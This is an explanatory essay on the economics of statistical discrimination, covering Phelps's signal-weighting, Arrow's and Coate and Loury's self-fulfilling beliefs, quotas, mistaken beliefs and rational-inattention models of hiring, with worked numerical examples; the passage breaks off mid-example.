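# Statistical discrimination and the cost of information in human and algorithmic decisions

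## What statistical discrimination is and where information costs enter

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that arises when a decision-maker uses a person's group (race, sex, age, nationality) to estimate something hard to observe about them, such as how well they would do a job. The decision-maker need not dislike the group. Most of the economic theory concerns employers, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, apply the same definition to college admissions officers, health care providers and police.

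A recruiter may have 300 applications for one opening and ten seconds to read each. The recruiter first reads the name at the top of the page, which suggests the applicant's sex and often their ethnic background. Most of the useful information about the individual applicant, such as what their last job actually involved or whether a gap in the dates was due to illness or dismissal, takes longer than ten seconds to find out. If the recruiter believes, rightly or wrongly, that people with one kind of name tend to do less well in the job, they may reject one applicant and keep another whose résumé is identical except for the name.

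The stack takes fifty minutes at ten seconds each and ten hours at two minutes each. The extra nine hours or so are an information cost, which is the time, effort, money or computation needed to learn more about an individual. When attention is the scarce resource, this is usually called an attention cost.

### Dislike and guesswork

The older economic explanation is that the recruiter would rather not deal with some people. Gary Becker set it out in a 1957 book. Economists call it taste-based discrimination, which means treating people differently because the decision-maker prefers one group, regardless of individual quality. An employer with this preference will turn away a good worker and bear the loss.

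The statistical explanation came about fifteen years later, from two economists working separately. Arrow circulated *The Theory of Discrimination* as a Princeton working paper in 1971 and published it in 1973 in a conference volume, Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in labor markets*. Edmund Phelps published "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" in 1972. People usually cite the two together, though Fang and Moro stress that they explain different things. Phelps started from groups that already differ in some way, while Arrow showed how initially identical groups could come to differ because employers expect them to.

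*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) has a simple example that shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Applicants take a test scored from 0 to 100, and the employer sets a passing mark for each sex. If the marks are 60 for men and 70 for women, a man with 65 gets the job and a woman with 65 doesn't. The same marks could come from an employer who dislikes working with women and wants ten extra points to put up with it, or from one who has no preference but thinks a woman's 65 predicts weaker work than a man's 65.

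CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop that the Computing Community Consortium held at Harvard, contrasts the remedies for taste-based and statistical discrimination. In theory, competition should reduce taste-based discrimination, because a firm without the distaste can hire the good workers whom its prejudiced rivals turn away. (Critics of Becker's model asked why prejudiced firms had then survived.) Competition does much less to stop statistical discrimination by an employer whose guesses are right on average, since a rival gains nothing by ignoring those guesses unless it knows more about the applicants. Better information about individuals helps in that case, but the report describes other policies against statistical discrimination as "less well understood".

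So it matters a good deal which problem a firm has. A work-sample test may change the decisions of a recruiter who was guessing at applicants' ability, but it will do little to change those of a recruiter who already knew an applicant was good and didn't want them anyway.

Some economists reserve the phrase "economic discrimination" for cases where two workers with the same expected productivity get different pay. Fang and Moro note that an employer who correctly estimates productivity from group averages does not discriminate in this sense, because each worker's pay matches what the employer has reason to expect of them. By contrast, according to Conversable Economist's *How Economists and Sociologists See Racial Discrimination Differently* (2020), sociologists generally count differential treatment by race as discrimination whether or not it is intended or comes from prejudice.

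### Three routes to the same gap

An employer who dislikes neither of two groups can still treat them differently, for at least three reasons. The groups may differ, on average, in the quality the employer wants. The employer may have better information about one group than the other. The employer may also hold false beliefs about the groups.

A test score is a signal, meaning an imperfect measurement of a person's quality. A sensible employer adjusts an applicant's score toward the average for similar people, and adjusts it more when the test is less reliable.

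Statistical discrimination can arise from a true difference between groups. If one group averages 70 in real ability and the other 60, and the test is unreliable, the employer might give equal weight to the score and the group average. When an applicant from each group scores 80, the employer then rates the first at 75 and the second at 70. In a similar textbook example, which Fang and Moro repeat, employers believe from experience that young women are more likely than men to leave work to raise children, so they hesitate to pay for women's training, even for women who have no plans to leave. A true gap in ability may itself be the product of earlier discrimination. In Arrow's theory, employers' low expectations can also produce one, because people who expect no reward for a skill have less reason to acquire it.

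A gap can also arise when both groups average 60 but the test is more accurate for one of them. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minority applicants as one possible reason. The employer gives the score three-quarters of the weight in the group with the more accurate test and half in the other. Two applicants with 80 again come out at 75 and 70, but the gap reverses at low scores, where two applicants with 40 come out at 45 and 50. The two groups get the same average estimate, but the group with the less accurate test is still at a disadvantage if the firm hires only applicants with the highest estimates.

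Finally, suppose both groups average 70 and take the same half-and-half test, but the employer wrongly believes that the second group averages 60. The estimates are again 75 and 70. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, which rests on false beliefs about the groups. Here, correct information about the group would help on its own, and so might competition, since a better-informed rival can hire the undervalued workers.

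An outsider who sees only how the employer treats the two applicants who scored 80 sees the same five-point gap in each case. Better information about individuals shrinks the gap, but the amount depends on the case. For example, if the difference between the groups is real and the test is good enough to deserve nine-tenths of the weight, the estimates become 79 and 78.

### Choosing how much to find out

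The calculations above take the test as given, but real decision-makers choose whether to gather more information and how much. The recruiter, for example, could read for two minutes but reads for ten seconds.

The cost of information was part of the theory early on. In Arrow's account, as Fang and Moro summarize it, employers can see a worker's race for free, must pay something to learn the worker's true productivity, and have some prior idea of how productivity is distributed in each group. Fang and Moro add that if learning a worker's productivity were free, employers would not need to use race as a substitute for it.

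An invented example shows the effect of such a cost. Suppose 10 in 100 applicants from one group suit the job, and 5 in 100 from another. Reading a résumé carefully takes $2 of the recruiter's time and settles whether the applicant is suitable. Finding a suitable applicant is worth $30 to the firm, so a careful read brings in $3 on average in the first group and $1.50 in the second. Since only the first figure exceeds the $2 cost, the recruiter reads every résumé from the first group and throws out every résumé from the second. The second group has half as many suitable applicants per 100 as the first, but none of them are considered.

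If the cost of a careful read falls to $1, while the recruiter's beliefs and the groups stay the same, it is worth reading everyone. The five good applicants then get their interviews on the same terms as anybody else.

The cost of reading also keeps mistakes from being corrected. At $2 a read, the recruiter never opens résumés from the second group. If that group also has 10 suitable applicants in 100, the recruiter is wrong about it but never sees the evidence that would correct the error. To check, the recruiter would have to pay for a batch of reads that they expect to lose money on.

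This example is more extreme than real life, and it depends on the recruiter rejecting applicants by default. A landlord who accepts nearly everyone is instead trying to catch the occasional bad tenant, and may look hardest at the people they trust least. But in both cases the decision-maker partly chooses how good the information about each group is, whereas the standard account treats it as a property of an unreliable test.

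Few recruiters do sums like these. Most use a heuristic, a decision rule that saves effort by ignoring some of the available information. For example, a recruiter might skip anyone with more than a year out of work. This rule takes seconds to apply and doesn't mention any group, but it will disproportionately screen out women if more women than men have taken that long off to raise children.

A career gap is then to some degree a proxy, a variable that gives indirect information about a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Postcodes are a familiar example of a proxy. If nine in ten residents of a district belong to one ethnic group, a rule based on living there applies mostly to members of that group.

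Software changes information costs but doesn't eliminate them. Recruiters can use it to screen thousands of résumés almost instantly, as CCC observes, so reading time is no longer the obstacle. But somebody still has to collect the data the software uses to make predictions, and there may be little data for some groups. The CCC report gives the example of facial recognition, which researchers found worked worse on dark-skinned people, partly because the training data included too few of them. A bad shortcut in a widely used program also affects applicants at every firm that uses it, while a single recruiter's affects only the résumés that recruiter reads.

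### Measuring unequal treatment

Several measures recur in research and regulation. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If 100 women apply and 5 get interviews, the selection rate for women is 5%. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines the impact ratio, for tools that select people, as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. If the rate is 5% for women and 10% for men, the impact ratio for women is 0.5.

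Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has been moving to rescind guidelines that contain the rule, and final action is projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The impact ratio measures results, which can differ between groups even when treatment doesn't. When a careful read costs $2, the second group's ratio is zero. At $1, the recruiter gives every applicant the same careful read and interviews every suitable one, but the ratio rises only to 0.5. The four-fifths rule flags both cases because both ratios are well below 0.8.

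A name-swap test, also called a correspondence test, measures treatment more directly. Researchers send out equivalent applications under names that suggest different groups and count the callbacks. If 1,000 applications under one set of names bring 100 callbacks and 1,000 under another set bring 70, the names are the likely reason for the gap. The $2 recruiter would fail such a test badly and the $1 recruiter would pass. But a recruiter who dislikes the second group would also fail, so the callback counts alone can't show whether the cause is dislike or a guess based on group membership.

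Researchers sometimes study the selection threshold itself with an outcome test, which compares how well the selected members of each group later perform. If the women a firm hires perform better than the men it hires, that is some evidence that the women faced a higher threshold, like the 70 against 60 in the earlier example.

### Explaining and justifying

The theory explains why people without prejudice might treat groups unequally, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Patty and Penn note in a footnote that the outcomes of statistical discrimination are no less harmful when the decision-maker has no preference against the group. The five good applicants in the bin have lost as much as they would have lost to a bigot. An accurate group average doesn't help them, because it doesn't describe them. Where the average is low because of past discrimination, acting on it continues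 the harm.

Under US employment law, a trait's correlation with skill isn't enough to justify using it in hiring. Patty and Penn describe a firm that can't observe skill, which may be correlated with both education and sex. The firm can legally hire based on education but not sex.

According to Quartz's *What is statistical discrimination*, the economist William Spriggs regarded statistical discrimination as an example of how racism has entered modern economic theory, because it lets bigoted beliefs pass as observation. That seems too strong a criticism of the whole theory, which allows for false beliefs and for group differences that employers themselves cause. But some evidence supports a narrower worry about how people use the theory. The sociologist András Tilcsik reported in 2020 that managers who had encountered it were more inclined to think stereotypes accurate and more likely to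 discriminate by sex in hiring. Telling them about criticisms of the theory reduced the effect.

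## The standard economic models

In the earlier examples, the employer gave half or three-quarters of the weight to a test score and the rest to the group average. Phelps's model shows where such weights come from.

### How much to trust a signal

Suppose that quality in a group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance v. Variance measures how widely the values spread, and is the square of the standard deviation. The employer can't see quality, only a signal, which equals the applicant's quality plus a random error. The errors average zero and have variance n, so a larger n means a noisier signal. The employer's best estimate of the applicant's quality is then

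estimate = (1 − b) × m + b × signal, where b = v / (v + n).

Variation in applicants' signals comes partly from differences in quality (v) and partly from noise (n), and b is the share that comes from quality. If an applicant scores 20 points above the group mean and b is 0.8, the employer should expect 16 of those points to reflect quality and 4 to reflect noise. With no noise, b is 1 and the group mean doesn't affect the estimate. As noise increases, b approaches 0 and everyone in the group gets nearly the same estimate. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that the formula is an ordinary regression, which an employer could in principle fit to records of how past hires performed.

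If two groups have the same b but different means, the estimates for two applicants with the same signal differ by (1 − b) times the gap between the means. Aigner and Cain noticed that each group's average pay matches its average productivity, but at every level of true ability, workers from the lower-average group can expect less pay than workers from the other group. They called this inequality "profoundly disturbing" but didn't count it as economic discrimination by the employer, because they thought the lower average would generally come from discrimination in schooling and training before anyone applied for a job.

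Unequal noise has its effect through b, which is smaller for the group with the noisier signal.

### A two-group screener

For example, a firm screens applicants from two equally able groups, A and B. Quality has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The test's noise has a standard deviation of 5 for A and 10 for B, so b is 100/125 = 0.8 for A and 100/200 = 0.5 for B. The firm knows all this, has no preference between the groups and cannot buy a better test.

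An applicant with a signal of 120 gets an estimated quality of 116 in group A and 110 in group B. If the firm interviews everyone whose estimate reaches 112, an A applicant needs a signal of 115 and a B applicant needs 124. The firm then interviews about 9.0% of A and 4.5% of B, an impact ratio of 0.5, even though about 11.5% of each group has a quality above 112. Fewer B applicants are interviewed because their signals are noisier, which keeps their estimates closer to the mean.

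| Bar on the estimate | Signal A needs | Signal B needs | Share of A passing | Share of B passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | 140 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 112 | 115 | 124 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 88 | 85 | 76 | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The disadvantage grows as the firm raises its bar. With a bar of 120, the impact ratio is below 0.2. Fang and Moro describe a related result by Cornell and Welch (1996), who model employers that receive more signals about one group than the other. As the number of candidates per vacancy rises, the probability that the better-known group fills every vacancy approaches one.

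With a bar of 88, the disadvantage reverses, and B applicants pass with lower signals than A applicants. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, call a market "cherry-picking" when the bar is above the average applicant and "lemon-dropping" when it is below. The same noise can therefore hurt a group in the competition for a top job and help it with a landlord who turns away only the worst prospects. Patty and Penn show that differences between groups in their means create different obstacles to making a decision rule fair than differences in their noise.

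### When noise lowers average pay

Now suppose the firm hires everyone and pays each worker their estimated quality. The average estimate is the same in both groups, so the noise doesn't affect average pay. B workers whose true quality is 120 get 110 on average, while equally able A workers get 116. At a true quality of 80, B workers get 90 on average and A workers get 84.

For this reason, Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps's model described economic discrimination. They also objected that Phelps had mostly assumed a more reliable signal for black workers than for white workers. The evidence they knew of suggested the opposite. The Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for black students, and the pay gap between black and white workers tended to widen with schooling and experience, whereas Phelps's assumption implied that it would narrow.

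Noise does lower a group's average pay if employers dislike risk. After the firm sees the signal, its remaining uncertainty about a worker's quality has variance vn/(v + n), which is 20 for group A and 50 for group B. In Aigner and Cain's version, the employer subtracts a penalty proportional to this variance from the worker's pay. If the penalty is a tenth of the variance, average pay is 98 in group A and 95 in group B.

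They doubted that the effect was large. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the least cautious employers would bid up the wages of group B. A large penalty would also make it profitable to design a better test. The pay gaps they wanted to explain, perhaps 10 to 30 percent between black and white workers with the same schooling, looked too big to result from risk aversion. The model also implies that B workers with low signals (below 90 in this example) earn more than A workers with the same signals, and they knew of no data showing that.

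A cut-off has a similar effect, as in the screener with the high bar. The low-scoring B workers who would have gained from the noise don't get hired, so nothing offsets the losses of the high-scoring ones. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other. A firm that hires only people it expects to be better than average then hires half of the first group and nobody from the second. They thought this model suited college admissions better than the labor market, though it could matter where wages are rigid.

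Noise can also affect ability itself. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, described by Fang and Moro, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for work. An extra point of quality raises a worker's estimate by b points on average, so with the screener's figures it raises pay by 0.8 of a point for an A worker and 0.5 for a B worker. Under the training costs that Lundberg and Startz assume, A workers would invest 1.6 times as much as B workers. Two groups that started with equal ability would then differ in average quality.

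### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

Lundberg and Startz still had to assume that the test is noisier for one group, whereas Arrow's two groups have the same training costs and face the same test. In his model, competition leaves firms no profit, so what they spend on testing comes out of skilled workers' wages.

In a hypothetical example, a skilled worker in a skilled job produces $100, the test costs $10, and unskilled work pays $30. If half of a group is skilled, the firm spends $20 on two tests for every skilled worker it finds and can pay that worker $80. If only one in five is skilled, the firm spends $50 on five tests and can pay $50. The gain from being skilled is therefore $50 in the first case and $20 in the second.

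Suppose that training costs $10 for 20% of the people in each group, $40 for another 30%, and $90 for the rest. If employers believe that 20% of a group is skilled, the gain from training is $20, so only the people who can train for $10 do so, and the belief is correct. If employers believe that half are skilled, the gain is $50, so the people who can train for $40 also do so, and that belief is correct too. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither employers nor workers have a reason to change what they do given what the other side does. Two identical groups can therefore stay in different equilibria indefinitely.

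Fang and Moro find a loose end in Arrow's version. A worker who fails the test gets nothing, so untrained workers would do better to take an unskilled job straight away, which would leave nobody for the test to catch. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, instead fix the wage for each job and let employers decide only who gets the better job. They considered this more realistic as well, because unequal pay for the same work is a flagrant violation of the law and fairly easy to detect, while unequal promotion is subtler. Their model runs as follows:

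1. Employers have a belief about what share of a group has trained for the better job.
2. The belief determines the standard, which is the lowest test result that gets a member of the group the better job. A more pessimistic belief means a higher standard.
3. The standard determines the return to training. This is the value of the better job multiplied by the amount that training adds to a worker's chance of getting it. The return is small if the standard is so low that nearly everyone gets the job, or so high that nearly nobody does.
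4. Workers train if the return is greater than their own cost of training, which varies from person to person.
5. The share who train either matches the employers' belief or doesn't. In equilibrium it does.

Coate and Loury give an example with three test results: pass, unclear and fail. In one set of their numbers, trained workers pass 70% of the time, untrained workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. To put this in dollars, suppose the firm gains $20 by promoting a trained worker and loses $30 by promoting an untrained one. Promotion is worth an extra $70 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100.

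The firm promotes workers who pass and doesn't promote workers who fail unless it is forced to. Whether it promotes workers with unclear results depends on its belief about the group. With these numbers, promoting them pays off only if at least half of the group has trained.

If the firm is optimistic about the group and promotes the workers it is unsure about, a trained worker is certain to be promoted and an untrained worker has a 20% chance. Training then raises the chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, which is worth $56 to the worker, and 56% of the group trains. If the firm is pessimistic and turns those workers down, a trained worker has a 70% chance of promotion and an untrained worker has no chance. Training is then worth $49, and 49% of the group trains. The cut-off for promoting the uncertain workers was 50% of the group being trained, so the firm's belief is correct in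 both cases.

A gap of seven percentage points in training leads to a much larger gap in promotions. The firm promotes about 65% of the group it is optimistic about and 34% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.53.

An employer who checked the records would find that the second group really was less well trained. As Coate and Loury write, "group identity conveys information only because employers expect it to". A single employer who understood this still couldn't change it, because workers decide whether to train before they know which firm they will deal with. The model doesn't explain which group ends up in the worse equilibrium. Fang and Moro note that theories of this kind generally attribute that to history.

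Coate and Loury assume fixed wages, so capable workers in the second group can't offer to work for less in return for a lower standard. Aigner and Cain had raised the possibility of such offers as an objection to a related model by Michael Spence, in which employers demand more schooling from one group. They argued that able workers could make these deals until the difference disappeared. Assuming fixed wages is reasonable where firms have set pay scales, but less so where people negotiate their own pay.

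In Coate and Loury's model, the favored group would lose nothing if the other group caught up. In later work by Moro and Norman, which Fang and Moro summarize, the groups' interests conflict because the market sets wages and firms need people in both kinds of job. When more members of one group train, skilled work pays less, so members of the other group have less reason to train.

### What a quota does

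A government could try to break the pattern by requiring firms to hold both groups to the same standard. But Coate and Loury point out that to enforce this, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees about each worker. They therefore study a quota under which firms must promote the same share of each group. Hiding group membership from employers is another option, but its effects are unpredictable when people respond to the rule. Patty and Penn's *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) describes a hiring model of theirs in which hiding group membership can help both applicants and the employer, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense.

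The quota works if raising the standard always reduces the share of a group that gets promoted, even after workers have adjusted their training. Equal promotion rates then require equal standards, which give both groups the same reason to train. They train at the same rate, employers come to see them as equal, and the government can drop the quota. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this when test results reveal little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Even then, employers may end up thinking less of the favored group rather than more of the other, which leaves both groups worse off.

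In the numerical example, the quota backfires when the group with the lower promotion rate makes up 5% of the workforce. The firm has to raise that group's rate from 34% to 65%. Because the group is small, promoting some of its workers who fail costs less than holding back workers with unclear results in the other 95%. At first the firm promotes everyone in the small group with a pass or an unclear result, plus about 14% of those who fail. Untrained workers have a better chance of promotion, and the return to training falls from $49 to about $48. Fewer people then train, so the firm has to promote more of those who fail, and the return falls again.

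This process ends with 44% of the group trained and the firm promoting about 21% of those who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Promotion rates are equal, but employers correctly think even less of the group than they did before the quota. If the government lifts the quota, employers go back to their old standard. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than pressing employers to promote them. Such a reward makes the better job more attractive without making it easier for untrained workers to get.

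The evidence that quotas backfire in this way is weak. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested the model in a laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears, but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. They attributed this to a certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a guaranteed outcome, such as promotion after training under the quota in the example above. A laboratory game can't settle what happens in real careers, but this result is a reason not to expect the patronizing equilibrium. According to Fang and Moro, when the market sets wages, a quota can also lower the pay of the people it is meant to help.

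### When employers are wrong

The main objection to all these models is that they assume employers' beliefs are accurate. In Phelps's model, the employer knows each group's average productivity and how noisy its test scores are. In Arrow's model and in Coate and Loury's, the belief may start as a prejudice, but workers respond in ways that make it true.

Aigner and Cain defended the assumption that employers judge groups accurately by arguing that competition would drive out those who did not. They considered mistaken beliefs an even less plausible explanation of lasting discrimination than prejudice, since prejudiced employers at least get some satisfaction for the money that discrimination costs them.

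This argument is weaker where employers get little feedback, as with the recruiter who never opens résumés from one group. Bohren and colleagues also describe how beliefs go wrong. People exaggerate traits that distinguish a group, for example by assuming that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. An employer may also know the average for a whole population but not realize that one group's applicants are unusually good.

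False beliefs make it hard for researchers to work out why an employer discriminates. Suppose two groups both have a mean of 100 and a signal weight, b, of 0.5, and a firm requires a signal of 124 from one group and 130 from the other. The firm may dislike the second group and require an estimate of 115 from it, against 112 from the first. Or it may require an estimate of 112 from everyone but wrongly believe either that the second group averages 94 or that its signals are noisier and deserve a weight of only 0.4. The firm would make the same decisions in all three cases.

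Data on how people perform don't solve the problem. They would show that the groups are equally good, and a researcher who assumed that the firm knew this would conclude that it disliked the second group, which is false for two of the three firms. A researcher could also miss a real dislike. If the second group really averages 94, an unprejudiced, well-informed firm would require a signal of 130, but a firm that disliked the second group and believed the groups were equal could set the same requirement.

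Most research has not considered whether discrimination comes from inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the cause was dislike or statistical discrimination, but only 7 tested for inaccurate beliefs. The other papers' conclusions may still be right, but where a paper inferred dislike because it found no real difference between groups, false beliefs could also explain the discrimination.

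They also ran a hiring experiment that shows how much the usual assumption of accurate beliefs can matter. Some participants answered a set of questions as "workers". Others, as "employers", saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one, knowing that they would earn more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (a difference small enough to be chance). Under the usual assumption, this would count as dislike of Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected the Americans to have done much worse. This mistake explained most of the gap in offers.

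Researchers can get around the problem by asking people about their beliefs or by giving them more signals of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. With four signals per applicant in the example above, b rises to 0.8 and the firm relies less on its prior beliefs. The gap of 6 points between the two requirements shrinks to 3.75 if the cause is dislike, but to 1.5 under either of the false beliefs. As more signals are added, the gap approaches 3 points for dislike and zero for the false beliefs. This method separates dislike from belief, but it can't show which belief is responsible or whether it is false.

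Researchers can also give employers accurate information about the groups and see whether they change their decisions. In the experiment, employers who learned the groups' actual average scores adjusted their next ten offers in the direction that corrected their mistakes. Bohren and colleagues argue that people whose false beliefs serve to hide dislike would be unlikely to do this.

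## Models in which attention is costly

The employer in Phelps's model can't choose how much to find out about each applicant. Economists study such choices using the idea of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims pioneered in 2003. People can't take in all the information available to them, so they focus on what is most likely to improve a decision and stop when the cost of learning more would exceed the benefit. "Rational" refers only to this weighing, and the beliefs behind it can still be wrong.

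### Deciding whether to look

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, applied the idea to employers and landlords. Their model has four steps:

1. The decision-maker sees which group an applicant belongs to, for example from the name, and has a belief about the average and the spread of quality in that group.
2. The decision-maker chooses how precisely to examine the individual. More precision costs more.
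3. The examination produces a signal, and the decision-maker combines it with the group average using Phelps's formula.
4. The decision-maker accepts the applicant if the resulting estimate is above a bar. The bar is the value of the alternative, such as waiting for the next applicant.

Only the second step is new. The decision-maker here chooses b, the weight on the signal, which the test determined in Phelps's model.

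In this model, "quality" means whatever makes an applicant worth accepting to the decision-maker, and Bartoš and colleagues allow it to include the decision-maker's tastes. A group's average quality may therefore be low because of a real difference, a false belief or dislike. All three affect attention in the same way, so unequal attention is not, on its own, evidence against prejudice.

Information about an applicant is worth something only if it might change the decision. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups and that the hiring bar is 0. The firm can learn an applicant's exact quality at a cost of 0.1. Otherwise it knows only the applicant's group.

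In a selective market, the higher group averages −0.5 and the lower group −1.5, so the firm would reject anyone it didn't inspect. In the higher group, 31% of applicants are above the bar, by 0.64 on average, so inspecting one is worth 0.31 × 0.64, or about 0.198. In the lower group, only 7% are above the bar, by 0.44 on average, so inspecting one is worth about 0.029. The firm inspects the higher group and accepts 31% of it, but rejects everyone in the lower group without inspecting them.

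In a lenient market, the higher group averages 1.5 and the lower group 0.5. The firm would accept anyone it didn't inspect, so inspecting an applicant helps only if it reveals a bad one. Because the higher group has few bad applicants, the firm accepts that whole group without inspection and inspects the lower one.

| Market | Group average | Value of inspecting | Firm's choice | Accepted | Actually above the bar |
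|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | −0.5 | 0.198 | Inspect | 31% | 31% |
| Selective | −1.5 | 0.029 | Reject unread | 0% | 7% |
| Lenient | 1.5 | 0.029 | Accept unread | 100% | 93% |
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.198 | Inspect | 69% | 69% |

The values repeat because they depend only on how far the group's average is from the bar. For a group whose average is d standard deviations from the bar, on either side, full inspection is worth φ(d) − d × Φ(−d), where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d and Φ(−d) is the share of the area under the curve more than d below its center. This value is greatest when the average is exactly at the bar and falls toward zero as the average moves away. Bartoš and colleagues prove that attention also falls with distance under other kinds of cost, including when the decision-maker acquires signals one at a time, each at the same cost.

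The lower group gets less attention than the higher group in the selective market and more in the lenient one, and is worse off for it in both. If the firm treated the lower group as it treats the higher one, it would accept 7% of the lower group instead of none in the selective market, and all of it instead of 69% in the lenient market. The lower-group applicants the firm rejects in the lenient market are below the bar, but so are 7% of the higher group, whom the firm accepts without examining.

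Partial inspection works in the same direction, because closer inspection spreads the estimates further from the group average. In the group that averages −0.5, 16% of applicants clear the bar when the inspection warrants a weight of 0.25, 24% when it warrants a weight of 0.5, and 31% under full inspection. When the group average is above the bar, closer inspection puts more applicants below it.

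The choice of attention can instead narrow the gap when the bar lies between the two averages. If the higher group averages 1.5 and the lower group −0.5, the firm accepts the higher group without inspection but inspects the lower one. As a result, it accepts 31% of the lower group, none of whom would otherwise have had a chance. The choice of attention widens the gap again if the averages are 0.5 and −1.5, because the lower group is then the one too far from the bar to be worth inspecting.

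### Changing the cost or the timing

In the selective market, the gap in acceptance rates first widens and then narrows as the inspection cost falls. If the cost is above 0.198, the firm inspects nobody and accepts nobody from either group. Between 0.029 and 0.198 it inspects only the higher group, and the gap is 31 percentage points. Below 0.029 it inspects everyone, and the gap is 24 points, which is the actual difference in qualification rates. A firm that cuts its cost from 0.25 to 0.1 therefore goes from rejecting everyone to treating the groups differently.

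The point at which the decision-maker learns the applicant's group also matters. In Phelps's model the timing makes no difference, because the employer ends up with the same information either way. When attention is costly, learning the group early from the applicant's name affects how much else the employer finds out. Bartoš and colleagues show that in both selective and lenient markets, revealing the group later can help applicants from the lower group and can't hurt them, provided that the decision-maker has assumed until then that they belong to the higher group.

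Removing names from applications is slightly different, because the firm knows that the pile contains both groups. In the selective example, the value of reading an anonymous application is the average of the two groups' values, weighted by their shares of the pile. If the lower group makes up less than about 58% of applicants, this average is above 0.1, so the firm reads every application and the qualified 7% get in. If the lower group's share is larger, the firm reads none. Hiding names can also backfire when the bar lies between the two groups' averages. A firm that assumes an applicant belongs to a group averaging 1.5 won't read the application, and if it then learns that the applicant's group averages −0.5, it will reject the application unread.

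In their 2013 working paper, Bartoš and colleagues add that improving a group's average has a larger effect when attention is a choice. If better schooling gradually raises the lower group's average from −1.5, the group's acceptance rate stays at zero until the average reaches about −0.9. Inspecting applicants then becomes worthwhile, and the rate jumps to 18%. Before that point, a better résumé doesn't help an individual in the group because nobody opens it.

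### Groups that are harder to read

Information about a group may also be poor because its members are harder to judge. In Cornell and Welch's *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (1996), employers can judge people who share their own background more accurately. Cornell and Welch expect the resulting discrimination to persist longest where quality matters a great deal but is hard to observe.

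*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) builds on a similar assumption. In its model, interviews and unstructured screening give noisier results for minority applicants than for majority ones, so the gap in callbacks grows as hiring relies more on subjective judgment and less on tests or credentials. Some of that noise may come from employers giving minority applicants less attention, so the two explanations can overlap.

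Explanations for unequal attention differ in what they imply across markets. If a group's applications take more effort to read, both a selective employer and a lenient landlord should read them less. A group with a different spread of quality should likewise get more attention in every market or less in every market. Only a difference in average quality makes the group that gets more attention change from one market to another. Field experiments in the published version of *Attention Discrimination* (2016) found such a change between employers and landlords.

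Decision-makers who shift their attention may still misjudge how much information is worth getting. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) ran an experiment on how people evaluate others and found patterns that rational models don't easily explain. Participants' failure to get enough information could also increase discrimination even when they gave both groups the same amount of attention. The Bartoš model may predict the direction in which attention shifts better than the amount of attention people give.

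### Workers who respond to attention

Bartoš and colleagues start from groups with different averages. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022), the workers start out identical, and the difference comes from how the employer examines them and how they respond.

An employer must promote one of two workers, Michael or Wendy. Each worker chooses high or low effort, which can also stand for training. High effort makes a worker more likely to be productive but subtracts from the worker's payoff. The promotion is worth 1 to the worker who gets it. The employer gains 1 by promoting a productive worker and 0 by promoting an unproductive one. The employer can learn about effort or productivity only by acquiring information, which subtracts from the employer's payoff. The employer chooses how to evaluate the workers at the same time as they choose their effort,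 so each side must guess what the other will do.

The employer can choose which distinctions to examine closely in the evaluation and which to leave vague. Since only the workers' relative productivity matters, Echenique and Li can describe the evaluation with three numbers: Michael's chances of promotion when he is more productive, when the two are equally productive, and when Wendy is more productive.

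They measure the cost of an evaluation by its mutual information, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability p, the entropy of whether it happens is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.33 for a 90% chance and zero for a certainty. The mutual information is the entropy of the promotion decision for someone who doesn't know how productive the workers are, minus the average entropy for someone who does. An employer who promotes at random, or always promotes Michael, incurs no cost, because the decision doesn't depend on productivity. The cost rises as the decision follows productivity more closely. Multiplying the mutual information by an attention cost, λ, puts it in the same units as the employer's gains.

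Echenique and Li consider an example with λ = 0.3. Michael works hard and is productive with probability 0.8, while Wendy does not work hard and is productive with probability 0.6. The employer's best evaluation is then as follows.

| | Michael more productive | Equally productive | Wendy more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Michael's chance of promotion | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

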